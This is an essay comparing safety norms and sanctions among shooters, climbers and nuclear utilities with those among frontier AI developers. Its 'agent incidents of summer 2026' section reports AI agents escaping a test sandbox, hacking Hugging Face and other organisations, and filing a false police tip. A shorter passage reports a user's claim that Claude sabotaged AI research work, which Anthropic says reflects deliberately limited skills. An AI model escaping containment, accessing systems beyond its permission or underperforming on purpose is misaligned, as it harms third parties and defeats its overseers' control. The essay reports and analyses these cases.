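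In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put players in groups of four and gave each player 20 tokens a round. They could keep their tokens or put them into a joint project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it earned the group 1.6 but left the contributor 0.6 worse off. In ten of the rounds, players could not punish each other. In another ten, they saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce each other's earnings. Each punishment point removed 10 per cent of the target's earnings from that round. One point cost the punisher one token, but ten points cost 30.

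| Groups | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every round | 3.7 tokens | 11.5 tokens |
| Same members throughout | 7.5 tokens | 17.0 tokens |

Players in the reshuffled groups paid to punish people they were unlikely to play with again. They also graduated the penalties without being told to. The further a player's contribution fell below what the others gave, the more punishment that player tended to receive. At first, punishment cost the groups more than they gained from cooperation, and they had a net gain only in later rounds.

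Elsewhere, players often punished people who had cooperated. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter had 1,120 students in 16 cities play a similar game, in which a player could spend one token to take three from someone else. In Boston, players mostly punished people who had contributed less than they had. In Athens and Muscat, they also spent a lot on punishing people who had contributed as much as they had or more, perhaps partly in revenge for earlier punishment. When punishment was possible, the average contribution was 18.0 tokens in Boston and 5.7 in Athens. Players punished people who contributed as much as they did or more most heavily in places where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging.

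The United States Practical Shooting Association guards against misuse of sanctions by having the range master review each disqualification. AI companies that punish each other informally have no such review, and a company might well punish a careful rival for commercial reasons.

A small fine can also increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. When parents came after closing time, a teacher had to wait with their children. After four weeks, six of the centres began charging 10 shekels, less than three dollars at the time, whenever a parent was more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups at those centres became about twice as common and stayed at that level even after the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week. Parents had apparently come to see the teacher's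 extra time as something they could buy.

Small fines didn't have this effect in Ostrom's villages because a Japanese villager who paid a detective in sake still had to face the neighbours and risked a much harsher penalty for repeat offences, whereas the day-care fine never rose. A small, fixed fine could easily become a price that AI companies pay to break the rules. In the compliance model, the developer's expected penalty was only a tenth of the gain.

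None of these experiments compared rising penalties with fixed ones, so they support graduated sanctions only indirectly.

### What others can do to an AI developer

Employees can start by complaining in private. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo in 2023 warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and later shared it with board members. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI had responded by giving him a formal warning. The company fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak and denied that his security complaint was the reason. The memo did OpenAI very little harm, and outsiders can't tell whether it led to better security.

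Public criticism has sometimes worked quickly. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Within days OpenAI apologised and began releasing former staff from those promises. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, reports that Anthropic had used similar secret clauses and gave them up only after the criticism of OpenAI. This practice was unusually easy to change, because both companies could end it with little sacrifice and both needed to keep attracting researchers.

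Researchers can also resign. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, and *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with him and said that Anthropic had no plan yet. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk, and AI company chiefs added to it by calling for a slowdown. But Anthropic had lost one researcher out of several thousand employees, and METR's assessment that autumn described faster progress.

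Larger departures can have unwelcome effects. Anthropic began in 2021, when seven people left OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. OpenAI lost some of its most safety-minded staff and gained a strong competitor, which gave both companies another reason to hurry.

Employees have also overturned a sanction by threatening to leave. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within five days.

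Customers can take their business elsewhere, but they often forget an offence quickly. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler. Wired later reported that the US government's purchasing agency then dropped a planned deal to offer Grok to federal workers. xAI apologised and changed the chatbot's instructions. Within a week of the incident, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, and the purchasing agency reached its own agreement with the company that September.

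Customers may also punish caution. In November 2026, Pietro Schirano, a developer who uses Claude for AI research, complained that the model had sabotaged his work, and he built a tool that sends that kind of work to rival models. Anthropic replied that it had limited some of the model's AI research skills during training (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*). One annoyed user makes almost no difference to Anthropic, but many would give it a reason to remove the limits.

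Companies can also refuse to deal with each other. According to Wired, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 because OpenAI's engineers had broken Claude's terms of service, which ban using it to build competing products. OpenAI said testing rival models was normal in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing, so OpenAI lost little more than the use of a rival's product. It is unclear whether OpenAI changed its behaviour. AI companies can act quickly against each other over a commercial rule, but the 2023 White House pledges and the Seoul pledges contain no such penalty for breaking a safety rule.

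Expulsion from an industry body would be the last sanction. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 annual report still listed every company that had joined, so the Forum had expelled nobody by then. Expulsion might not hurt a company much, since xAI trained frontier models without joining the Forum. It could also make everyone less safe, because the expelled company would no longer receive the Forum's warnings about flaws and attacks.

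### "Not a safe AI company"

The most prominent public sanction against an AI developer so far came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* is three sentences long and was organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It says Anthropic warns that people could lose control of self-improving AI, and that such AI could put too much power in too few hands, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and calls on people to reject what the signers see as a reckless attempt to gain power.

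*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026), a report for the Swiss news site Watson, put the number of signers at about 430 by the following evening. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 by 24 November. The signers include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

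The Center for AI Safety announced the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) summarises the statement's three charges: that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Most of the supporting detail comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). According to the institute, a leaked 2023 presentation told investors that Anthropic was planning an algorithm for "AI self-teaching", and the company's 2026 share prospectus said that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its own code. The institute also says Anthropic would not back a California safety bill in 2024 until legislators removed important provisions,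 and it cites experts' criticism of a federal bill that Anthropic drafted, which leaked in October 2026.

The charge about self-improving AI is the strongest, because Anthropic's own documents support both parts of it. Anthropic could reply that other companies would build such systems anyway, and less carefully. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) admits to having no confident answer on whether that justifies taking part, but argues that a company that takes part must also do everything it can to change the circumstances that forced the choice.

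The other charges are less clear-cut. Anthropic did weaken its pledge, but it published the new policy and its reasons, so "quietly" seems unfair. Its record on legislation is mixed. It endorsed California's Senate Bill 53 in 2025, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged its draft federal bill stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. But in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he doubted that the bill was better than no law at all, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

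The signers may have punished the wrong company. In July, the Future of Life Institute's experts gave Anthropic the highest safety grade of nine companies. In November, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement and called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies". Some of those involved also have ties to competitors. Igor Babuschkin, a signer, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI for a symbolic one-dollar salary.

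These ties don't make the charges false, and the signers had a reason to single out Anthropic. They object to how it uses its reputation for safety, and that objection doesn't apply to companies without one. A company can be the most careful in its field and still be too reckless. But punishing the company that promised the most risks leading its competitors to promise less.

An Anthropic spokesperson defended the company in general terms, telling Nolan that it had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company could succeed commercially. This doesn't answer the main charge, because a company can compete on safety and still speed up the development of technology it considers dangerous.

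The statement did not stop the share sale, which raised a record sum of more than $81 billion. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, and by 28 November its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion. AI shares had been falling generally that month, so the drop is weak evidence that the statement had an effect. The statement may do more harm to recruitment, since many of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

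The signers also gave Anthropic no way to make amends. They named no particular breach in their statement and set no condition for withdrawing the criticism, whereas a disqualified shooter knows which rule was broken and can return for the next match. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's president, was clearer in separate comments, saying that Anthropic should stop pursuing self-improving AI and push for laws that would make its competitors stop too. But Anthropic would have to abandon a central part of its research, which is a great deal to ask as a first step.

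### The missing middle steps

Shooters who break the rules face several possible penalties between a private warning and exclusion from the sport, whereas AI developers face very few penalties apart from any the law imposes.

| Step | Practical shooting | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Informal warning | A word from an officer or friend | Private complaint |
| Order to stop | Any range officer can give one | No other company or industry body can give one |
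| Finding that someone broke a rule | Range master, with a right of appeal | Evaluators' reports, at companies that admit them |
| Required correction | Retraining or a rules course at some clubs | None |
| Temporary exclusion | The rest of the match, or longer at some clubs | None |

Public grading partly fills the gap, because a company can lose a grade and later regain it. In the summer 2026 edition of its safety index, the Future of Life Institute moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh. Grades attract attention, but they cover so many kinds of conduct that a company may not know which change matters most, and nobody can require the company to change.

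A required correction would be the most useful addition. An independent body could find, for example, that a company had released a model without running a test it had promised, and give it 30 days to run the test and publish the result. If the company missed the deadline or did the same thing again, it might have to pay for extra outside testing of its next few models. After that, the Forum could suspend the company's vote and its right to advertise membership while still sending it safety warnings. When UIAA withdraws a label from a faulty product, the manufacturer similarly knows what failed and can apply again.

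Companies would have to agree to these penalties before they knew which of them would break a rule first. The American chemical industry ran a safety code for years without formal penalties, so AI companies may well prefer to do the same. They would also need to keep rivals from abusing the process. If competitors decided each case, they might use small breaches to slow a company that was ahead of them, and an agreement to withhold services from that company could break competition law.

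Business partners could apply pressure without such an agreement, but many of them profit from the developer's success. Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic, and either could make careful testing a condition of the contract. But both also own shares in Anthropic, so a penalty that delayed its next model would cost them money too.

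## Shared risk and who gets hurt when a rule is broken

A penalty is one reason to keep a safety rule. The accident itself is another, but only for people whom it would harm. An accident in a group can harm:

- the person who broke the rule
- the people who were in a position to stop the breach
- the whole group, if it loses its range, its insurance or the public's tolerance.

In the compliance model, h is larger when breaking a rule endangers the rule-breaker, and p is larger when it endangers people nearby, because they have a selfish reason to watch. A loss to the whole group may add very little to one member's h, but it gives all the other members a reason to object.

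### Climbers on one rope

Mountaineers on steep snow often tie themselves together so that the others can hold anyone who slips, but one person's fall can also pull everyone off. On 14 July 1865, seven people were descending from the first ascent of the Matterhorn on one rope when Douglas Hadow, the least experienced of them, slipped and knocked over the guide below him. Their weight dragged off two more. All four died, and the other three probably survived only because the rope broke.

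When climbers are roped together, one climber's mistake may hurt them all, and any of them can act beforehand to help prevent it. A climber who thinks a companion is too tired can insist on turning back, and the companion can hardly carry on alone.

Partners at the foot of a cliff share less of the risk. In Karr's example of the unchecked knot, the partner on the ground could have prevented the accident, but she was in much less danger from it than the climber.

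### A death at a match

In practical shooting, the official in the best position to stop a careless competitor also stands close to the gun. On 7 November 2020, a range officer died at the Genesee Conservation League, a gun club in Penfield, New York. The Associated Press (2020) reported that the officer, a 67-year-old club member, was officiating at a USPSA match when a competitor's gun went off by accident.

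Early accounts conflicted, and in one, the competitor was reloading while moving. In an update, GAT Daily (2020), a gun news site, cited eyewitnesses who said the pistol missed its holster after the "Make ready" command, fell, and hit the concrete floor hammer first. The pistol was a CZ Shadow, which has no firing-pin block, a part that helps stop a dropped pistol from firing.

The danger gave the officer good reason to watch closely, but watching could not protect him once the gun was falling. Only an earlier decision could have done that, such as a rule about which pistols competitors may use. Disqualifying a shooter for dropping a gun also comes too late to stop the shot, although it gives shooters a reason to practise holstering.

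Supporters of the sport had claimed that nothing like this had ever happened. *Superstition Reigns* (2015), an article in the National Rifle Association magazine America's 1st Freedom, said there had never been "a direct bullet-caused injury" at a USPSA match. When the magazine asked how many rounds USPSA members fired per injury, USPSA could not give a figure because it did not know of any injuries. That is weaker evidence than a complete record showing none.

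Other shooters' accounts cast doubt on the claim. *Viral Video*, an article in another gun magazine, RECOIL, reports that competitors in action shooting have very occasionally shot themselves in the leg while drawing or holstering, or through an arm or leg while moving. The article covers several organisations' matches, so those injuries may have happened outside USPSA. The National Range Officers Institute (NROI) has also warned members about a pistol that fired in its holster because the shooter switched off the safety catch too early and the holster then flexed and pressed the trigger.

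Deaths seem to be very rare. GAT Daily could not confirm an earlier death at a USPSA match in the United States, though it found that a competitor had accidentally killed himself at a Canadian match in 2017. America's 1st Freedom assumed, as a low estimate, that 400 clubs each held nine matches a year with 35 shooters. That makes 126,000 entries a year, or about 2.6 million from 2000 to 2020, with one confirmed death. One death is too few to establish a rate, and the long-run rate could be as high as one in 500,000 entries or far lower.

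Nearly all the known victims were shooters who hurt themselves, and the exception was the officer beside a shooter. Shared risk should work best in cases like this, because the people in danger can also prevent the accident.

### A near miss on video

The RECOIL article describes an exception to this pattern. A competitor, apparently at a club match, started shooting a stage while a man was still among its walls collecting spent cartridge cases. The shooter was well into the stage before the man realised what was happening. The man escaped unhurt, and a video spread widely online.

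Neither the shooter nor the officer was in the line of fire. The officer should have searched the stage and shouted that the range was "going hot", and RECOIL assumes that nobody had searched it properly. The man's ear protection kept him from hearing the shooting at first. Solid walls near the start hid him from the officer, but he was visible through mesh barriers before the officer, the shooter or the person filming noticed him.

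The video threatened the whole sport. RECOIL's writer feared traditional gun clubs would use it as an excuse to restrict or ban action shooting, and argued that ranges would not host an unsafe sport and insurers would not cover it. Competitors and match directors were angry at the lapse. The article recommends see-through barriers, simpler stages, and a dedicated officer for each group of shooters, even at small matches.

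Many clubs depend on a range that somebody else controls. NROI's *Archives for July 2025* (2025) includes a reply to members who had written about banning certain guns after a discussion on social media. It explains that a USPSA club must obey the rules of any separate organisation that runs its range. A nervous range owner can therefore restrict a match without asking the sport's elected board.

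Losing a range would hurt every member, but that prospect does little to deter any one of them from being careless. If all of USPSA's 40,000 members shared the loss from an accident equally, the careless member would bear only 0.0025 per cent of it. The other 39,999 would bear the rest, so the threat of losing a range works mainly by giving them a reason to correct a careless shooter.

It also gives them a reason to keep accidents quiet. "I wish this video was not out for public consumption," RECOIL's writer admits about footage of a near miss, before using it to explain how clubs could prevent another. Without the video, few clubs could have learned from the incident.

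### Strangers on Everest

On Mount Everest, paying clients and competing guide companies changed who shared the risk with whom. *The Times They Are a Changin'* (Savage and Torgler, 2013) describes the earlier Himalayan climbers as a small community whose members met repeatedly. A climber who refused to help someone might get no help on a later expedition. In 1994, after this community had begun to break up, several Sherpas went to fetch tents while a member of their Taiwanese expedition lay dying. Climbers still punished the Sherpas, who could no longer work in Tibet.

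Commercial expeditions became common from about 1988, and some clients paid as much as $65,000. Many did not know the other people on the route and never expected to climb with them again. A client who gave away oxygen or lent a guide for a rescue could lose the chance to reach the summit. Clients who expected others to rescue them might also take more risks.

Two incidents in May 2006 made these worries famous. David Sharp, climbing alone, sat dying about 300 metres below the summit while an estimated 40 climbers passed him on their way up, and only a few helped. Later that month, Lincoln Hall's Sherpas left him near the summit and reported him dead. Another team found him alive the next morning, and several expeditions helped rescue him. Both men were on the same crowded mountain, so crowds and paying clients cannot fully explain why only one was rescued. Bad information also mattered,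 because another expedition had reported that Sharp was beyond saving.

Savage and Torgler studied the records of 6,350 Himalayan expeditions between 1950 and 2009, 770 of them commercial. They reasoned that a team that stopped to help, or gave up out of respect for the dead, would be less likely to reach the summit. When someone died, 81 per cent of commercial expeditions still succeeded, compared with 38 per cent of non-commercial ones.

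Commercial expeditions also succeeded more often when nobody died, so Savage and Torgler adjusted for mountain height, team size, oxygen use and other factors. After these adjustments, a death lowered a non-commercial expedition's chance of success by 24 percentage points. The estimated drop for commercial expeditions was 11 points, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. Only about 48 commercial expeditions had a death. A rough comparison of the two estimates suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 18 per cent of the time. The figure falls to about 4 per cent in an analysis that does not adjust for expedition length.

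The study also contains no observations of anyone helping or refusing to help. After a death, a team might turn back because of bad weather or lost supplies. It might also help an injured climber who survives and so isn't counted as a death. Savage and Torgler themselves advise against taking the results at face value.

Savage and Torgler found that among non-commercial expeditions that hired no Sherpas, a death lowered the chance of success by 25 percentage points before 1988 but only 12 points afterwards. Among all non-commercial expeditions, the effect barely changed. They suggest that Sherpas kept up the custom of helping while other climbers were abandoning it. This is plausible because Sherpas return every season and meet the same people, as the early climbers did.

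The death rate on Everest fell even though climbers helped each other less. *Mountaineers on Mount Everest* (Huey, Carroll and colleagues, 2020) compares 1,916 people who first tried Everest in the springs of 1990 to 2005 with 3,408 who did so between 2006 and 2019. The share who died fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, while the share who reached the summit roughly doubled, from 33 to 65 per cent. The later climbers had less experience in Nepal, but experience there did not affect the chance of dying in either period.

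Crowding had no clear effect either. On 23 May 2019, 396 people tried for the summit. About 1.0 per cent of the climbers who attempted it on that season's two busiest days died, compared with 1.2 per cent on the other days. In 2018 nobody in the sample died while trying for the summit.

These figures do not prove that crowding is safe. Huey and colleagues tested only two seasons, with so few deaths that they could easily have missed a real effect. Climbers also crowd onto the mountain in good weather, which may hide the harm that queues do. The data on experience are also incomplete, since they leave out climbs in the Andes, Alaska and other ranges outside Nepal and its borders.

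Better forecasts, equipment and fixed ropes probably made up for some of the lost mutual help. Savage and Torgler note that competing companies had tried to share the cost of fixing ropes along the route at the start of the season, although any climber could use the ropes without paying. Rivals can evidently cooperate on safety when their clients all need the same ropes.

The study of deaths also leaves out the hired high-altitude workers and excludes all of 2014, when an avalanche killed 16 of them. Clients may have become safer partly by paying others to take risks for them, which a death rate for clients alone would not show.

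### What an AI developer has to lose

The hypothetical AI developer in the compliance model bears only 1,000 of the 1,000,000 units of harm its accident would cause, but a real developer's share could be much larger. Its staff and their families would be exposed to an engineered epidemic like everyone else. A disaster could also destroy the company or lead governments to restrict the whole industry. If six companies shared the losses from a crackdown equally, the one responsible would bear a sixth of them, a far larger share than a careless shooter's.

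This is the best argument for trusting the developers' own caution, and it deserves weight when a disaster could kill everyone. But people sometimes accept serious danger to themselves. Recent first-time climbers on Everest faced about a 1 per cent chance of dying, and many of them must have known roughly how big the risk was. An AI executive might accept the same odds for wealth or fame, or because they sincerely believe AI will cure diseases. A 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people would mean 80 million expected deaths, but the executive would fear for their own life no more than the climber does.

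Most possible accidents are also smaller than this, and their victims are more likely to be outside the company. A hospital suffers at once if an AI agent's attack shuts down its computers, while the developer may lose only some customers. The developer gets most of the profit from releasing the model early, and may fear that a rival will take the lead if it waits.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that competition encourages AI companies to put advancing their models ahead of thorough safety work. They want the law to hold developers responsible for more of the harm. Courts can already find a company negligent for following a careless industry custom. In 1932, an American court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver, although few tugs carried one.

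Such rulings would raise h, but it would still be less than H. A 1957 American law caps nuclear operators' liability for an accident at the most that the industry's insurance can cover. Kierans and colleagues point out that this cap doesn't limit the size of the accident. Even without a cap, a company can't pay out more than it owns, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company is worth.

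The threat of a crackdown may also deter the leading company less than the likely damage would lead us to expect. If a government slowed every developer equally, the leader would still be ahead. A company that cares mostly about its position might prefer a crackdown on everyone to slowing down alone.

### Races in which everyone can lose

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between developers who would all lose everything in a disaster. It finds that they may still skimp on safety.

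Each team in the model has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the powerful AI first. That AI is safe with probability s. If it is unsafe, every team gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival, and when e is 1, losing is as bad for a team as an unsafe AI.

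Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − d. The second team then expects to get almost s − d, whereas it would get (1 − e)s by letting the leader win. Overtaking pays if

s − d > (1 − e)s, or s > d/e

If the leader chooses a safety level above d/e, it therefore gives its rival a reason to overtake. The chance of disaster is 1 − d/e, or zero if the lead, d, is at least as large as e.

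| Leader's advantage, d | Disaster if e = 1 | Disaster if e = 0.5 | Disaster if e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a single race with one winner, in which every precaution costs speed. The teams choose their safety levels once, with no laws and no way to make a binding agreement. In reality, several companies sell frontier AI models at the same time, and some safety work makes a product more useful. Still, the model shows that a shared disaster may not be enough to make rivals careful if they also dread losing to each other.

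Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can grow when teams know more about one another's capabilities. An outside evaluator's report on how fast one company is improving could therefore make its rivals hurry, whereas a trustworthy report on its precautions might reassure them. The model doesn't cover the second possibility, because its teams cannot check a rival's precautions and respond.

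*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, assumes that a disaster harms only the company that skipped the precautions. In a simplified version with two companies, skipping precautions doubles a company's speed but brings a probability p of losing everything. If both take precautions, they share a prize of 1 and expect 0.5 each. If both skip them, they finish in half the time, which doubles the value of the prize per year, so each expects 1 − p. Both would therefore be better off taking precautions if p is above 50 per cent.

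A company that can't tell what its rival will do may still skip the precautions. If it thinks the rival is equally likely to be careful or careless, it expects 0.25 from being careful, because a careless rival would beat it, and 1.5(1 − p) from being careless. Carelessness therefore looks better until p reaches 83 per cent. When p is between 50 and 83 per cent, the companies may end up in a race that leaves both worse off.

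When the chance of a disaster is below 50 per cent, both companies gain from racing and neither has a selfish reason to want a rule against it. But this calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else, so a 10 per cent chance of a disaster might be a good bet for the companies even though it is a terrible one for the public.

### The agent incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, explains that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with some safeguards lowered. The models got out of the closed test environment through a flaw in another company's software, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to find secret information that would help them with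 the test.

In early August, Young (2026) reported in *Anthropic finds three hacks by its AI models after OpenAI disclosure* that Anthropic's models had hacked outside organisations too. The Associated Press's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) describes how a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while carrying out practice tasks on random websites. The police site marked the tip as spam.

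By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Most of the episodes had caused no known real-world harm.

The people exposed to these agents had no authority over them. An officer on a shooting range who sees a muzzle swing round can shout "Stop". Hugging Face could only defend its own systems while OpenAI's test continued, and the staff who could have stopped the test were not among those it harmed.

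OpenAI also missed an earlier warning. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts by 13 May and used them to send strangely formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Other researchers thought the agents were looking for a way in. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence that this led to the July break-in. But Wiedermann-Moeller argued that OpenAI could have prevented the break-in if it had noticed the behaviour in May, and OpenAI has accepted that some early signals should have prompted a faster response.

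In another case, involving the software repository RubyGems, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff only learned their AI was responsible after an outside safety group found the activity. A shooter who nearly hits someone usually knows it within seconds, but a company's staff can't be frightened by a near miss they don't know about.

OpenAI did bear some of the consequences. By late September it had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July, and it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. These delays were expensive, so h was well above zero, but they did not stop OpenAI's competitors from training their own models.

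It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's failure harmed other companies. Stegmüller, in *Hugging-Face-Hack*, reports that the European Commission's AI Office demanded detailed information from both OpenAI and Anthropic. But Anthropic had incidents of its own to explain, so the demand on it may not have resulted from OpenAI's failure. A better test would be whether regulators put new demands on a developer whose agents had done nothing wrong.

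Some proposals would have affected such developers. *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes renewed calls for regulation the day after OpenAI's disclosure. Texas congressman Greg Casar wanted safety tests and the disclosure of security incidents to be mandatory. Several American AI executives later called for a slowdown, partly because of the threat of attacks by uncontrolled agents. They may have felt that they shared the danger, but a company gives up little by calling for a general slowdown until it slows down itself.

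The failure might even help some of OpenAI's rivals, if customers agree with Hugging Face's co-founder, Thomas Wolf. He thanked OpenAI for its openness but saw the attack as a reason to value open-weight models. He argued that companies under attack need powerful AI tools within hours or even minutes, without first having to apply to a developer for access.

The strongest argument for shared risk among AI companies was that one disaster would bring a crackdown on them all. On 26 September, Marcus (2026) complained in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* that the American government had not opened an investigation or even made a statement. Marcus is a longstanding critic of the industry, and a government may be slow to act for many reasons. But two months of apparent inaction gave companies less reason to fear a crackdown. An incident that killed people might bring a very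 different response.

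## Companies as members in nuclear power and chemicals

Safety norms that work for hobbyists may not work for companies. A shooter who breaks a rule is held personally responsible, while the managers who set a company's safety budget answer to shareholders and worry about rivals. Nuclear utilities and chemical manufacturers in the United States offer a fairer test, because each group set up a common safety programme after one accident had turned the public against the whole industry.

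### How nuclear utilities inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's rules was not enough, and that the industry should "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, the same year. They feared that after another accident anywhere, all of them could lose their plants. INPO's founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", and the title of Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) echoes his words.

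According to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the institute evaluated each plant about every 17 months against standards broader and stricter than the legal minimum. It told utilities what to achieve and let them decide how. It also studied equipment failures and mistakes at every plant, and warned other plants if the same thing could happen to them.

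INPO has no legal power over anyone, so it relies on the chief executives. It grades each plant from 1 (the best) to 5, keeping the grades from the public but revealing them to the heads of all the utilities at a private meeting. An executive whose plant gets a poor grade has to face colleagues who could lose their own plants if that plant has an accident. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, called chief executives' involvement "the key to the success of INPO" in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

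Insurance adds to the pressure. INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the utilities own together. It covers damage to plants and part of the cost of buying electricity elsewhere while a reactor is shut, so a badly run plant costs the other members money. The blogger Jack Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also made all reactor owners help pay for an accident at any one of them. Devanney argues that this had created a "suicide pact", which overstates the law's effect in 1979, when each owner's share was at most $5 million per reactor, far less than the cost of losing the right to run a plant.

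This system has a government backstop, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses plants, can shut them down and fines their owners. NRC inspectors must read INPO's reports but may not keep copies or base regulatory action on them. INPO told GAO that publicity would make staff less candid and encourage utilities to aim only for the legal minimum. But in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already sent the utilities a confidential one. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway.

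Peer pressure can also be slow. INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years without getting its problems fixed. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a damning assessment, and early in 1988 the company's two most senior executives left.

### How much safer did INPO make reactors?

American reactors operated about 60 per cent of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal. None has melted down since the accident. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, who credits INPO with today's high levels of safety and calls its process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Camacho also cites a 1998 model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology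 that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns.

It is much harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every nuclear utility joined, so researchers can't compare members with similar non-members. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and from the late 1990s specialist companies bought many of the plants. INPO executive Jeff Place said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the utilities' own teams deserved most of the credit, and he also named several other industry bodies, including the jointly owned insurer.

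A single meltdown is also weak evidence. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island and have run for more than 4,000 since. Even if the risk per reactor-year had never changed, the one meltdown would have had about a one in ten chance of coming that early.

Running time measures reliability, which only partly overlaps with safety. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a utility saves money by preventing the faults that cause one. But a utility can also keep a reactor running by putting off an inspection. In 2002, after INPO had been evaluating plants for two decades, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

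Inspectors had missed serious problems at Davis-Besse before. In the summer of 1984, an NRC team reviewed how the plant was managed. Equipment failures and operators' mistakes later disabled the plant's feedwater system, and NRC staff told GAO that their focus on management had not revealed the danger. The NRC then began to examine the safety equipment itself, from design to testing.

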